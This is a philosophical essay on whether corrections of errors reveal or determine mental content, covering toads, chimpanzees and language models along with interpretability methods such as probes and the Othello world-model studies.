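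A model that rightly changes its answer after someone objects may still have the representation that caused the mistake. It can use the objection as evidence of what the speaker thinks and predict which reply would now be acceptable, much as Buckner's daughter might have stopped saying "kitty" because adults laughed. We could check whether the model also changes its answers to related questions the speaker has not mentioned, and whether it keeps the new answer when a different speaker asks.

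A correction made in conversation will not normally carry over to a new one, because the model's weights have stayed the same. The conversation is like a single trial with the chimpanzees' boxes, in which an animal could change its mind about where the apple was without changing its concept of an apple. Vafa and colleagues do allow a foundation model to learn from examples in its prompt instead of through retraining, so it makes sense to speak of learning in conversation. But a changed answer that disappears with the conversation is weak evidence that any of the model's states has become a better indicator of something.

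### Learning about text or about the world

Language models also learn from their own prediction errors, at least in the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Because the text supplies the right answer, this looks like the kind of learning Buckner's theory requires. But it is unclear whether the model's states come to track coconuts better or only how people write about coconuts.

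The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 100 texts contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and 90 continue with "Canberra" and 10 with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 has an average error of 0.33, using natural logarithms. If it instead gives the correct answer 0.99 and Sydney 0.01, its average error rises to 0.47. On these texts, correction therefore leads the model to give the wrong answer as often as the writers did.

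That favours the view that learning converges on the distribution of text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites Patrick Butlin's doubt that next-token prediction can give a model's states the function of carrying information about the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for a related conclusion in 2020 with a story about an octopus, retold in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025). Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus listens in, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and replies itself. It may answer a message about coconuts sensibly, but it has no way of connecting the signal with coconuts.

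Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Tracking the world may be a good way to predict text. In the example, a model could do better than 90% and 10% if it learned that atlases give "Canberra" and that the mistake mostly occurs in careless conversation. Separating what the capital is from what a particular writer believes would help it predict both kinds of writer. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein grant that the first stage of training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but argue that language models have internal states that represent the world and that training is the kind of selective process teleosemantics requires.

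If learning from sensory input can lead to content about the world, the fact that a model learns from text can't show that its learning leads only to content about text. Someone could insist that the model has learned only what is written in atlases, as opposed to what people say in conversation, but could insist in a similar way that the fox's learning converged on a pattern of sights and sounds and not on ducks.

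But a quack on the pond comes from a duck that is there at the time, whereas people write about coconuts that are absent, imaginary or already eaten. Williams regards this as a serious obstacle to grounding a model's content in correlations between words and things. He thinks models might instead represent the world through internal structures that mirror it, provided they use the resemblance to succeed at a task. However, a model's states might mirror the world only because they mirror text, which itself partly mirrors the world. It is hard to find a task that a text-only model performs well because its states resemble the world, and not just because they resemble the text.

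Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for such a task in the later stages of training. After learning to predict text, most chatbots undergo further training on human preferences. People favour accurate answers, among other things, so this training may select internal states that help the model get facts right. If so, these states could acquire functions that concern the world, even in a model with no eyes or body.

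This argument is promising for anyone who derives content from a history of selection, but awkward for Buckner's forward-looking theory. The raters are outside teachers, and they can only favour answers they believe to be accurate. If most of them thought that Sydney was the capital, training would push the model towards answering "Sydney". When the raters check the facts, their corrections do push the model towards the truth, but only because the raters have already found it out.

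Language models that can use other software could learn without a rater. A model could predict what a short computer program will print, run the program and learn from the difference. The output would still be text, but it would depend on what the program does, not on anyone's opinion of it. Experimenters could choose programs that people commonly misread, so that the usual written explanation conflicts with the actual output. If the model's errors led it to abandon that explanation, and it then correctly predicted the output of new programs of the same kind, it would have learned something beyond what people tend to write about them.

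## Evidence from neurons and network activations

Nearly all the evidence so far has been behavioural. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has a representation at all. He imagines Maha, who drives from work to her children's school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map in her head, but she could also have tried every road, or turned right at each corner out of habit in a town where that happens to work. If she never arrives, she may still have an excellent map but have run into roadworks. To find out, we would have to look at what guided her. Biologists have done this with toads, and computer scientists with artificial networks.

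### The cells behind the toad's response

The toad's response to prey begins in the retina, where three kinds of cell respond differently to moving things and send signals along the optic nerve. Egan explains in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that none of their patterns of response matches what a toad chases. Toads usually turn towards "worm-like" things, which can be any length but have a constant width and move in the direction of their longest side. Cells called T5-2 respond selectively to these things. They are in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that contains several maps of the visual field, and their activity makes the toad turn without any further processing.

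The cardboard strips that Ewert moved lengthwise around his toads were worm-like in this sense. A strip of the same size and colour moving broadside would not be, so "small dark moving speck" only roughly describes what triggers the response.

The frogs with an injured thalamus that tried to catch an experimenter's hand could still snap, but they had lost much of their selectivity. Selectivity therefore seems to depend partly on the thalamus, while snapping can occur without it.

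These findings show where to look for the vehicle, which the behavioural evidence left open. The best candidate is activity in the T5-2 cells, not in the optic nerve. The findings also narrow down the content, because each cell responds only to things in its own small part of the visual field. Whatever a cell's activity represents, it represents as being in a particular place.

In her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander argues that the activity represents a moving worm-like thing at that place, because this is what the cells respond to selectively. A cardboard strip activates them, but prey that doesn't look like a moving worm does not, so "prey" describes their responses only loosely. Neander adds that a theory of visual processing is meant mainly to explain how the toad processes what it sees, rather than to justify the toad's behaviour or explain why its vision evolved.

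She does not use the rule Dretske suggested in 1988, which selects whatever the cell's activity makes most probable. Suppose that when the cell fires, there is a 90% chance of a worm-like thing in its small patch of the visual field and a 99% chance of one somewhere in the left half. The rule would select "somewhere on the left", yet the toad turns to the correct spot.

### Egan's objection

Egan thinks that Neander's study of the toad should end the argument among supporters of teleosemantics about what the toad represents, but she denies that it supports teleosemantics itself. For that, Neander needs the science to rely on the idea of a normal function, like the heart's function of pumping blood. According to Egan, biologists assumed nothing about how the T5-2 cells evolved when they worked out what activates the cells and what the cells make the toad do. She concludes that Neander has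 the order of explanation backwards, because no one could say that the cells' function was to detect worm-like things until this work was done.

Egan also distinguishes correct processing from mistakes without appealing to evolution. Suppose a device adds numbers, and we have worked out which of its physical states stands for which number. The device adds correctly if the states for 57 and 43 lead to the state for 100, and makes a mistake if they lead to the state for 99. If damage leaves it in a state that stands for no number, it has broken down rather than made a mistake. Egan says that much of vision science has this form. Researchers identify a mathematical operation, such as calculating how quickly brightness changes across an image, and then explain why it helps an animal see in its normal surroundings.

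We set the standard of correctness here by deciding to treat the device as an adder. A device that turns 57 and 43 into 99 is correct if we say that it computes some other operation, which is close to the worry about rules that Fodor took from Kripke. This need not trouble Egan much, because she regards talk of what the toad's cells represent as a convenient gloss. Once we know what activates the cells and what they do, she thinks, calling them representations of worm-like things adds nothing of theoretical importance. On that view, the recordings don't settle whether the content is "fly" or "speck", but they give us less reason to care.

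Egan seems right about the order in which biologists made their discoveries. But she also says that theorists begin by observing that a system succeeds at some task, and she describes the toad's task as recognising prey. A toad that turns towards cardboard fails at that task. Theorists therefore had a standard of success concerning prey before anyone recorded from a cell.

### The same recordings, a different content

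Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from the toad's success at catching prey but reaches a different conclusion from Neander's. He agrees that the scientists wanted to know how a toad keeps track of prey well enough to survive, but he thinks this question makes sense only if what the toad represents can differ from what it can tell apart. He also thinks modest contents explain failure poorly. A toad that moves somewhere full of small dark moving things that aren't flies will do badly, even though on Neander's account its states will mostly be correct.

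Neander could answer that her account also explains the failure, because the toad correctly detects small moving things, which are not food in its new environment. Shea attributes the failure to a mistake and Neander would attribute it to the environment, but both accounts predict that the toad will go hungry.

Shea's own theory bases content on the correlation that most directly explains how the animal does what evolution or learning equipped it to do. It excludes "little black thing" for much the same reason as Millikan's theory does. Shea accepts that "fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain the animal's success equally well, and that the content is indeterminate between them. He does not dispute any of the recordings. He and Neander disagree about what content should explain, and a more detailed map of the tectum would not resolve that disagreement.

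Anatomy can help more in settling what a state represents when the system has several parts. The human visual system has separate stages that respond to features such as colour and motion before it identifies an object, and the outputs of those stages have many uses. Shea's theory gives the early states modest contents and the later ones more ambitious contents. He sees no such division in the toad's prey-catching system, at least in the simplified version that philosophers discuss. If biologists found one, his theory might assign different contents to some of the toad's states.

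What one part of a system represents can also limit what another part represents. Shea describes a system in the prefrontal cortex that judges a display of moving dots sometimes by colour and sometimes by direction. One state registers the colour, and could mean either "most of the dots are red" or "the display is red overall". Another state registers that colour will determine the reward, and it could refer to colour in either of the same two ways, which gives four combinations. The system's choices make good sense only if both states refer to colour in the same way, so two of the four can be ruled out. The wiring gives no reason to prefer either of the remaining two.

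### Reading and changing a network's activations

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but a list of numbers doesn't show what the numbers are about. A common tool for interpreting them is a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read some property of the input from the activations. Yetman's example is a network that translates between English and French. To find out whether one of its layers carries information about the language of a sentence, we would:

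1. give the network many sentences and record the activations in that layer;
2. label each set of activations "English" or "French", according to the sentence that produced it;
3. train the probe to predict the label from the activations;
4. test it on sentences that played no part in its training.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

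The h's are the activations, and training sets the weights and the constant b. In this example, a score above zero could mean "French" and a score below zero "English".

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects the success of a probe with a standard measure of information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we see the activations, and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. If half the sentences are French, we start with one bit of uncertainty. A probe that is right 90% of the time for both languages leaves about 0.47 bits, so the activations must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the language.

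A complex enough probe might work out the answer by itself, using information that the network could never extract. Researchers therefore prefer small, linear probes. If one of these can extract the language from the activations, the later layers of the network probably could too. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't read.

A successful probe may also be detecting something other than the property it was trained to detect. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes did well on statements like those in their training set, but much worse on negated versions of the same statements, and some scored below chance. They had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training set, much as the CoinRun agent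 learned to run to where the coin usually was.

A probe also does not show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers need to intervene by changing the activations while the network is running and observing the effect on its output. If erasing information about whether a subject is singular or plural makes a model choose the wrong verb form, the model was relying on that information. If the output does not change, the model may not use the information, or may have a second copy of it elsewhere. One set of activations can also carry information about several properties, so a careless intervention may change more than the experimenter intended.

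### A board inside the network

Othello became the standard test case for these methods. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network on game transcripts that listed only the moves, so the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. At its best, it proposed a legal move 99.99% of the time. To test whether it had just memorised games, they trained it again without a quarter of the possible lines of play. On ordinary games, it still proposed legal moves 99.98% of the time.

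They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. They could predict whether a square was black, white or empty, but only with a non-linear probe. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe worked when they labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move.

As a simplified example of why the labels matter, suppose the network has a number for each occupied square, +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours.

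| Disc on the square | When black is to move | When white is to move |
|---|---|---|
| black | +1 | −1 |
| white | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe can read "mine" from this number but not "black", because a black disc produces +1 on half the moves and −1 on the other half. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the number with whose turn it is, which requires a non-linear step. This encoding makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, since the same rules apply to both.

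Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white", so both descriptions fit the game equally well. Examining the network's activations gave a reason to prefer one of them, which its list of legal moves could not have done.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the activations to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network was evidently using these activations, but it did not always need them. Late in a game, it often computed a move before it had finished computing the state of the board, presumably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

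*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven language models. With enough training data, all seven predicted the next move almost perfectly. The researchers then tried to align the different models' learned features of the game state in one shared space. They regard the results as the most solid evidence so far that such models learn the board. The agreement among the models makes it less likely that the first network was a fluke. But all seven learned from the same kind of transcript, so their features might also align if they had learned some other regularity that helps to predict moves.

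Other studies suggest a less orderly representation of the board. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the original network worked out the position using many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than one consistent method. When Vafa and colleagues retrained their Othello networks, the networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. This result is compatible with the success of the probes, because a network can carry information about every square and still rely on something coarser when it learns a new task.

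### When a state counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a representation. Harding proposes stricter criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. The activations should carry information about a property, the system should use that information to perform its task, and the activations should be able to misrepresent the property.

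She includes misrepresentation because it explains failures. Suppose a language model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state of the model can represent a noun as a verb.

Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a model that gives a singular subject a plural verb has misrepresented the subject. We would first check whether a probe decodes "plural" from the activations. If it did, we would push the activations towards "singular" and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then produced the correct verb, this would be evidence that the original activations had misrepresented the subject.

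The test works because everyone agrees beforehand that the state is supposed to be about the subject's grammatical number. Millière and Buckner say that the method needs a theory of content to set the standard of correctness. Without one, the method can't distinguish a state that is wrong from one that merely caused an unwanted result.

The same test on the frog wouldn't settle whether its states represent prey or specks. Suppose an experimenter suppresses the state that a pellet sets off, and the frog leaves the pellet alone. Someone who labels the state "prey" would conclude that this corrected a misrepresentation, while someone who labels it "speck" would conclude that it prevented the frog from detecting a speck that was really there. Comparing the accuracy of probes won't help either. A probe for "speck" will be right more often than one for "prey", but preferring it for that reason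 assumes that a state represents whatever it indicates most reliably, which is the assumption in dispute.

Yetman does not include the ability to misrepresent among his conditions for representation. He counts a state as representing something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so makes possible robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state helps to cause the behaviour. He calls behaviour robust if small changes in circumstances would not disrupt it, whether or not it succeeds. A driver who always reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will consistently get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but not that a state could be about something without being able to be wrong about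 it.

Williams does require success at a task, at least for states that represent the world by resembling it, because such resemblances are easy to find. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in three language models with a standard map of how similar different colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. For Williams, this does not yet show that the models represent colours, because the match might not contribute to their success at any task.

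### Cues and their usual causes

Requirements like these exclude as content any property that the activations carry no information about or that makes no difference to what the system does. They are less useful for deciding whether a system represents a cue or the cue's usual cause. The male hoverfly's detector carried information about fertility, although the male could not see fertility itself. Similarly, a toad's T5-2 cells carry information about prey because they carry information about worm-like things, which are usually prey.

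Both contents also pass Yetman's other tests. The toad can exploit either kind of information by turning, its turning is related both to worm-like things and to prey, and the cells help cause the turning. An intervention would not show which content is the right one. If an experimenter stimulated the cells in an empty tank, the toad would presumably turn even though nothing was there, and its state would be wrong whether it meant "worm-like thing" or "prey".

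Yetman makes a similar point about V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Its cells most directly indicate patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain processes their signals as information about objects. He concludes that a correlation can be indirect without being spurious. That seems right, but someone who prefers the modest content could reply that the brain processes the signals as information about light, which happens to be a good guide to objects.

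The same gap remains in much larger networks. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its original strength, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even said it was the bridge. The experiment shows that the pattern affects what the model writes about, but not whether it represents a bridge in San Francisco or a topic that people write about, because strengthening either representation would produce more sentences about the bridge. Yetman discusses the experiment and leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

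Recordings could still improve a revision test. The toads that refused bumblebees after a sting might have changed the state that makes them turn, or they might have kept that state and learned not to act on it. An experimenter could test this by recording from the T5-2 cells before and after the sting. If the cells still fired at bumblebees, something else must have stopped the toad, and its refusal would be no evidence that the cells had become better at indicating anything. If the cells stopped firing at bumblebees, the state itself would have changed. But if they also stopped firing at the harmless robber flies, there would still be no sign that they had become better at detecting food.

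## What a pattern of correction cannot decide

Suppose we found an animal that learned much better than a toad. We could give it evidence of every mistake it was able to notice and record how its cells changed. This would let us reject many descriptions of what its states represent. But there would be others we couldn't rule out however long the experiment went on, because they predict exactly the same changes.

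### Contents that predict the same corrections

The argument for this limit is short. Suppose an animal's state, N, has one of two contents, and we want to know which.

1. The animal revises N only if it can detect a difference between what N led it to expect and what it then perceives.
2. A claim about what N represents predicts revisions by implying which occurrences of N were mistakes.
3. If two contents agree about every occurrence in which the animal could detect a mistake, they predict the same revisions.
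4. No revision test can therefore favour one of these contents over the other.

A bird might peck at small dark things when they move, and learn from the results. An experimenter could offer it flies, plastic beads and scraps of beef on a moving thread.

| If the state represents | A fly | A bead | A scrap of beef |
|---|---|---|---|
| a small dark moving speck | correct | correct | correct |
| a fly | correct | error | error |
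| an attached part of a fly | correct | error | error |
| food | correct | error | correct |
| food close enough to affect the bird | correct | error | correct |

The test sorts these five contents into three groups. It can choose between the groups but not between contents in the same group. If the bird's state stops responding to beads but still responds to beef, the last two rows fit best. If it stops responding to both, "fly" fits better than "food". Without the beef, there would be only two groups, and "fly" and "food" would be in the same one.

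Adding beef helps only if the bird can notice that beef isn't a fly, and that depends on what N leads it to expect. If the bird expects only a good taste and a full stomach, beef gives it no evidence of a mistake. If it also expects wings and buzzing, beef should surprise it. But the bird might still eat the beef, so the experimenter would have to measure its surprise or record from its cells as well as count its pecks.

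No such addition could separate "fly" from "attached part of a fly". The contrast comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* includes "undetached fly part" and "fly stage", a brief period in a fly's existence, among the candidates for what the frog represents.

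Counting does not settle whether an animal represents rabbits or rabbit parts because, as Quine argued, we can also reinterpret the words for number and sameness. If an animal sees one rabbit go behind a screen and is surprised when two come out, it seems to be counting rabbits, since even one rabbit has many parts. But we could also say that the animal expected all the parts to belong together and was surprised to find some that didn't. The same kind of choice remains in the case of the coloured dots that Shea describes, where two states had to be interpreted together but more than one way of doing so made sense.

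The last row of the table adapts a problem raised by Christopher Peacocke. Food so far away that its light could never reach the bird will never cause the bird to make a mistake, so no correction can show whether the bird's state covers such food. Shea excludes contents that are restricted to food within light's reach, because causal explanations do not normally mention such restrictions. That is a good reason, but it comes from how we explain things, not from what the bird does when it is wrong.

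The same limit applies outside the study of minds. Physicists can measure the charge of some electrons, but they cannot show by measurement that electrons beyond the reach of any instrument have the same charge. As with "fly or pellet", it seems unfair to expect a theory of content to solve this general problem alone. Pairs such as "fly" and "food" are more troublesome, because both contents are natural and the animal may never meet one without the other.

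For some learners, there may be no fact about which of two things they represent. William James thought that we do not at first distinguish the contraction of the diaphragm from the expansion of the lungs, because we never experience them apart. He thought we learn to separate them only with the help of a theory that gives them different causes and effects. On Buckner's account, a learner without such a theory tends to use a single state for both, and it would be odd to insist that this state represents only the diaphragm's contraction.

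### What the animal needs

A sceptic about chimpanzees could accept all of Buckner's theory and still maintain that their learning leads them to represent "line of gaze" and not "seeing". Buckner suggested in 2014 some experiments that could test versions of this claim, such as whether chimpanzees can learn that a blind animal's line of gaze is not threatening, or adjust when only the food in a competitor's line of gaze is safe to take. If a chimpanzee learned to ignore a blind competitor's gaze, its state would no longer fit "line of gaze". But it would still fit "line of gaze from working eyes", which the sceptic would obviously propose next.

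Buckner also replies that chimpanzees have no reason to track line of gaze except as evidence of seeing. A subordinate chimpanzee wants to avoid a beating, and the dominant attacks because it sees the subordinate taking food, not because its eyes point in a certain direction. If chimpanzees learn new cues as well as the sceptics concede, we should expect them to learn cues that help them track seeing.

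Part of this reply is an empirical claim about dominant chimpanzees, which experimenters could test by distracting a dominant or covering its eyes. But even if seeing is what leads to an attack, it doesn't follow that the subordinate's state represents seeing. That conclusion also requires the principle that a state represents what the animal needs to track, rather than the sign it uses to track it. Millikan would accept something like this principle, but Neander would reject it. The experiment was supposed to help us choose between "seeing" and "line of gaze" without first choosing between their theories.

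The appeal to needs also doesn't clearly show that the subordinate's state represents what the dominant sees. A dominant that has just eaten may see a banana and not bother to fight for it. The subordinate most needs to track whether taking the banana will lead to a beating, so by the same reasoning its state might represent "food that will get me beaten".

An experiment could help here. Suppose a well-fed dominant animal watches someone hide a banana, ignores it, and returns hungry a few hours later. If the subordinate took bananas freely while the dominant was full but now avoids this one, it has apparently kept a record of what the dominant could see. That would favour "seen by the dominant" over "dangerous to take", although "was in the dominant's line of gaze" would fit just as well.

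Buckner can use an animal's needs in two ways. They can help us predict which new cues the animal will learn, in which case the experimental result still determines the answer. But if the result fits both "seeing" and "line of gaze", and we choose "seeing" because that is what matters to the chimpanzee, we have based that choice on his theory rather than on the experiment.

Buckner admits that his reply works less well for weight. Chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones seem to choose the stones by weight, taking account of how hard the nuts are and how far they must carry the stone. Daniel Povinelli argues that they may represent only the effort of lifting a stone. Unlike line of gaze, effort matters to a chimpanzee in its own right, because the animal would rather avoid it. So "weight" and "effort to lift" are both reasonable accounts of what the chimpanzee needs to track.

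In this case, an animal's corrections might be better evidence of what it represents than its needs are. Suppose a chimpanzee can choose between a heavy stone that is easy to grip and a lighter one so awkward that it takes more effort to lift. A chimpanzee that used effort as a sign of a good hammer would choose the awkward stone and find that it cracked nuts poorly. If it came to prefer the heavier stone, and then chose correctly among new stones whose weight and effort also conflicted, we would have some evidence that it was learning about weight. But it might instead be learning which stones hit hard, and it might also represent effort when deciding how far to carry a stone.

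### States that resist correction

The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, which is a problem for a theory that connects content to correction. If the visual state never improves, then by Buckner's principle about being fooled indefinitely, it might represent only "lines with this arrangement of arrowheads". It would then be correct, and there would be no illusion.

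The illusion may be less of a problem than it seems. Our vision distinguishes lengths well in most other circumstances, so saying that it represents length doesn't go far beyond what it can discriminate. People can also know that the lines are equal without having practised on them. The visual system could learn from errors in its own predictions even if it can't learn from a ruler, and only an experiment could show how much it would improve. If these replies fail, Buckner could exclude visual experience from his theory, but then another theory would have to explain why the visual state is about length.

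Shea regards persistent errors as useful evidence of what a state represents. He points out that scientists can often see that an animal's behaviour has gone wrong, for example because the animal hesitates or harms itself, before they know what it has misrepresented. They can then trace the problem to its source, whether or not the animal ever corrects it.

A harder case would be a woman who can no longer learn anything new after a brain injury, but who still recognises apples and knows that they grow on trees. She picks up a wax apple, bites it and says, "That's not an apple," then does the same thing the next day.

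Her injury does not seem to have changed her concept from "apple" to "apple-looking thing". If it had, she would have had no reason to say, after biting the wax object, that it was not an apple, since it still looks like one. She can recognise each mistake, but doing so does not make the next one less likely.

Buckner's definition may allow her to keep her concept of apples. It refers to properly functioning error correction, and hers is impaired, so we could ask what she would learn if it worked. He also reserves his strictest verdict for agents that are "constitutionally incapable" of becoming more reliable, which could describe frogs but not people with injuries. But imagine a creature whose brain is in exactly the same state as hers, and whose species could never learn more than she can now. Both would bite the same wax apples and make the same remarks, yet on this reading only she would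 have a concept of apples. This is hard to accept if content is supposed to depend on the agent's own abilities and not on its history.

Bielecka and Miłkowski's weaker condition, that a system must be able to detect its errors, fits this case better. The woman meets it every time she bites the wax. But with this condition we lose the series of revisions that was supposed to show what a state was about. We can use what the woman says instead, but we would have much less evidence for an animal that could detect its errors without learning from them.

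Buckner refuses to ascribe any content that goes beyond what an agent could learn to discriminate. In a note to his 2022 paper, he explains that allowing such content would prevent experiments from resolving disputes in the way he proposes.

Shea rejects the stricter view, which he attributes to Neander, that animals without concepts can represent only what they can now discriminate. He calls this view verificationist, meaning that it confuses what a state is about with how the animal could check it. He accepts that the kimus, who climb hills towards the red sunset and so escape their predators, would represent the predator-free direction even though they have no sensitivity to predators. Buckner would not ascribe that content to them if they also could not learn.

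Buckner is right that his restriction makes ascriptions easier to test. But Shea wants content to explain why an animal succeeds, and the absence of predators explains why the kimus survive even if they could not discover that there are none. An ascription that is hard to test should be made cautiously, but the difficulty doesn't show that it is false.

### Does correction reveal content or create it?

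Whether corrections determine content or are only evidence of it matters most when the environment changes. Suppose two three-year-olds have the same brain states and the same experience of house cats, and each sees a tiger and calls it a big kitty. One will grow up in a city full of cats, while the other is about to move to a nature reserve with many tigers and no house cats.

For Buckner, the content of each child's concept depends on which revision is by far the most likely in her environment. The first child's concept will almost certainly become better at picking out house cats, so her remark was a mistake. The second child's concept may become better at picking out tigers, in which case her remark may have been true. If her family had missed their flight and given up on the move, the same remark might have been false.

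Buckner could avoid this by counting only the environment in which the child made the remark. But children do most of their learning later, often somewhere else, and he would have to explain why the place where the child spoke matters more than the places where the child later learns.

Other theories also allow the environment to affect content. Shea thinks that many animals have a system for comparing the sizes of collections. An animal that has learned to choose the larger collection, whatever kind of thing it contains, represents number in general. A system that worked in the same way might represent only the number of fellow fish if it had evolved to guide a fish towards larger shoals. This difference comes from a past environment, which can help explain why the animal has the state, whereas the second child's future on the reserve does not help explain why she said "kitty".

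Shea also describes how we learn to recognise faces. When someone learns to recognise a new person, the resulting state refers to the person who caused it to develop. Suppose a man meets Ann once, and then meets only her identical twin, whom he takes to be Ann. Each meeting makes him better at recognising the twin. It would be strange to conclude that his state was about the twin from the start, before he had met her. Buckner's definition covers properties, not individual people, but the same thing could happen with two species that look alike.

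These cases are a reason to treat corrections as evidence of what a state represents, not as what makes it represent that. The man's later improvement would normally be good evidence of whom he first learned to recognise, but here it is misleading because someone has taken Ann's place. Similarly, the child on the reserve might have had a concept of cats that gradually became a concept of tigers.

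However, if we treat corrections only as evidence, we need a further theory to say what determines content. If corrections determined content, there would be nothing more to discover about what an animal's state represents once we knew all the corrections it would make. Where "fly" and "food" predict the same corrections, we could say that the state's content is indeterminate between them. If corrections are only evidence, the state may still represent one and not the other, and this further theory has to say what makes that so.

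### Content as an explanation of success

Shea's theory is one candidate. Fodor claims that selection cannot distinguish flies from small dark things if the two always occur together. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that two properties can always occur together even though only one of them is a cause. His theory can therefore rule out "speck" as what the frog represents without requiring the frog to learn anything.

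As with the toad, Neander would instead want content to explain what makes the frog snap. Shea's theory also leaves open the choice between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", but he thinks we should not expect much more precision from such a simple system.

Another of Shea's examples is a bigger problem for Buckner, although Shea uses it against Ryder, Martínez and Artiga. A rainforest frog lays its eggs in small pools, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. It finds them by the sight, smell and usual location of the plants. The plant explains why all these signs occur together, but the frog needs water. If it laid its eggs in a suitable pool elsewhere, that would not be a failure. Shea concludes that the frog represents the location of water.

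Suppose that a frog like this could learn by correcting its predictions. In his 2022 paper, Buckner expects such learning to lead mostly to natural kinds. The pitcher plant is a natural kind, and a state that tracked it would help the frog predict a shape and a smell as well as a pool. But in 2014 he described learning as leading towards the categories an animal needs to track better, which here would be pools of water. The two descriptions agree only when the kind of thing that best predicts what the animal will perceive is also what it needs. Where they differ, Buckner has to say which one determines content, because a revision test could show at most which of the two categories a particular animal's learning leads towards.

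### Content as a useful description

Egan calls trying to decide what the frog's state really represents something of a "fool's errand", and thinks that different purposes justify different choices of content. As the last section described, she regards talk of what the toad's cells represent as a convenient gloss. She distinguishes two kinds of content. Mathematical content specifies the calculation a system performs, such as subtracting one quantity from another, and would be the same in any environment. Cognitive content relates that calculation to a task, such as seeing or grasping, in a particular environment.

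She illustrates the difference with an imaginary device called Visua, which calculates depth from the slightly different images in two eyes. On Earth its states correlate with the edges of objects, so a textbook author says that it represents edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical device's states correlate with shadows, and the device also helps its owner to see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author says that the device represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. Nothing is wrong with the new description, but readers on Earth find it much less helpful.

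In these terms, the fox's learning rule has mathematical content. It subtracts an expected value from an actual one and adjusts two weights, and would do so whether the numbers concerned ducks, decoys or share prices. "Duck" belongs to the gloss, which we choose because we want to know how foxes find ducks. The fox makes a mistake only relative to the task of finding ducks.

Undetectable differences are not a problem for Egan's account, because if two descriptions predict the same corrections, we can choose whichever is clearer. Experiments still matter to her, because if the bird in the table learned to ignore beads but not beef, "food" would become a more useful description than "speck". We also can't choose any content we like, because the description has to explain how the system manages its task in its normal surroundings.

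One objection to Egan's account is that a scientist must already have thoughts about flies and specks to choose between the two descriptions. If the scientist's thoughts were also about flies only because somebody found it useful to describe them that way, we would have to ask the same question about that person's thoughts. Egan limits her account to the states that computational theories of the mind describe, and does not claim that these theories have yet explained how thoughts come to be about things. Her account could therefore be right about the toad's midbrain and still leave open what makes a person's belief be about a rabbit.

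### Can we say what an animal without language believes?

Donald Davidson and Stephen Stich doubted, for different reasons, that we can state the contents of animals' beliefs in our own words. Both doubts apply to a dog that barks up a tree and seems to believe that a squirrel is there. Starzak and Newen examine the two arguments in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*.

Davidson held that a belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs. To believe that a squirrel is in the tree, a dog would need endless true beliefs about squirrels and trees, for example that trees are plants and can burn. If it had too few of these beliefs, or too many false ones, nothing would make its belief about squirrels in particular. Davidson concluded that dogs have no such beliefs. A revision test would not have changed his mind, because a dog could learn to distinguish squirrels perfectly from toy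 squirrels and still know almost nothing else about them.

Stich drew the weaker conclusion that a dog might have beliefs, but that we could not say what they were because it shares too few of ours. He could accept a dog's correcting its own behaviour as evidence that it had believed something false, and still object to our using the word "squirrel" to report that belief.

Starzak and Newen reply that we can have good reason to think an animal has beliefs before we can say exactly what they are, depending on how flexibly it uses its states. One person who believes the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan, while another stays at home for fear of skin cancer. The belief alone does not determine what they do, because it combines with their desires and other beliefs. Starzak and Newen think that if an animal's behaviour shows this flexibility, we can ascribe beliefs to it whose contents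 are approximate but still explain what it does.

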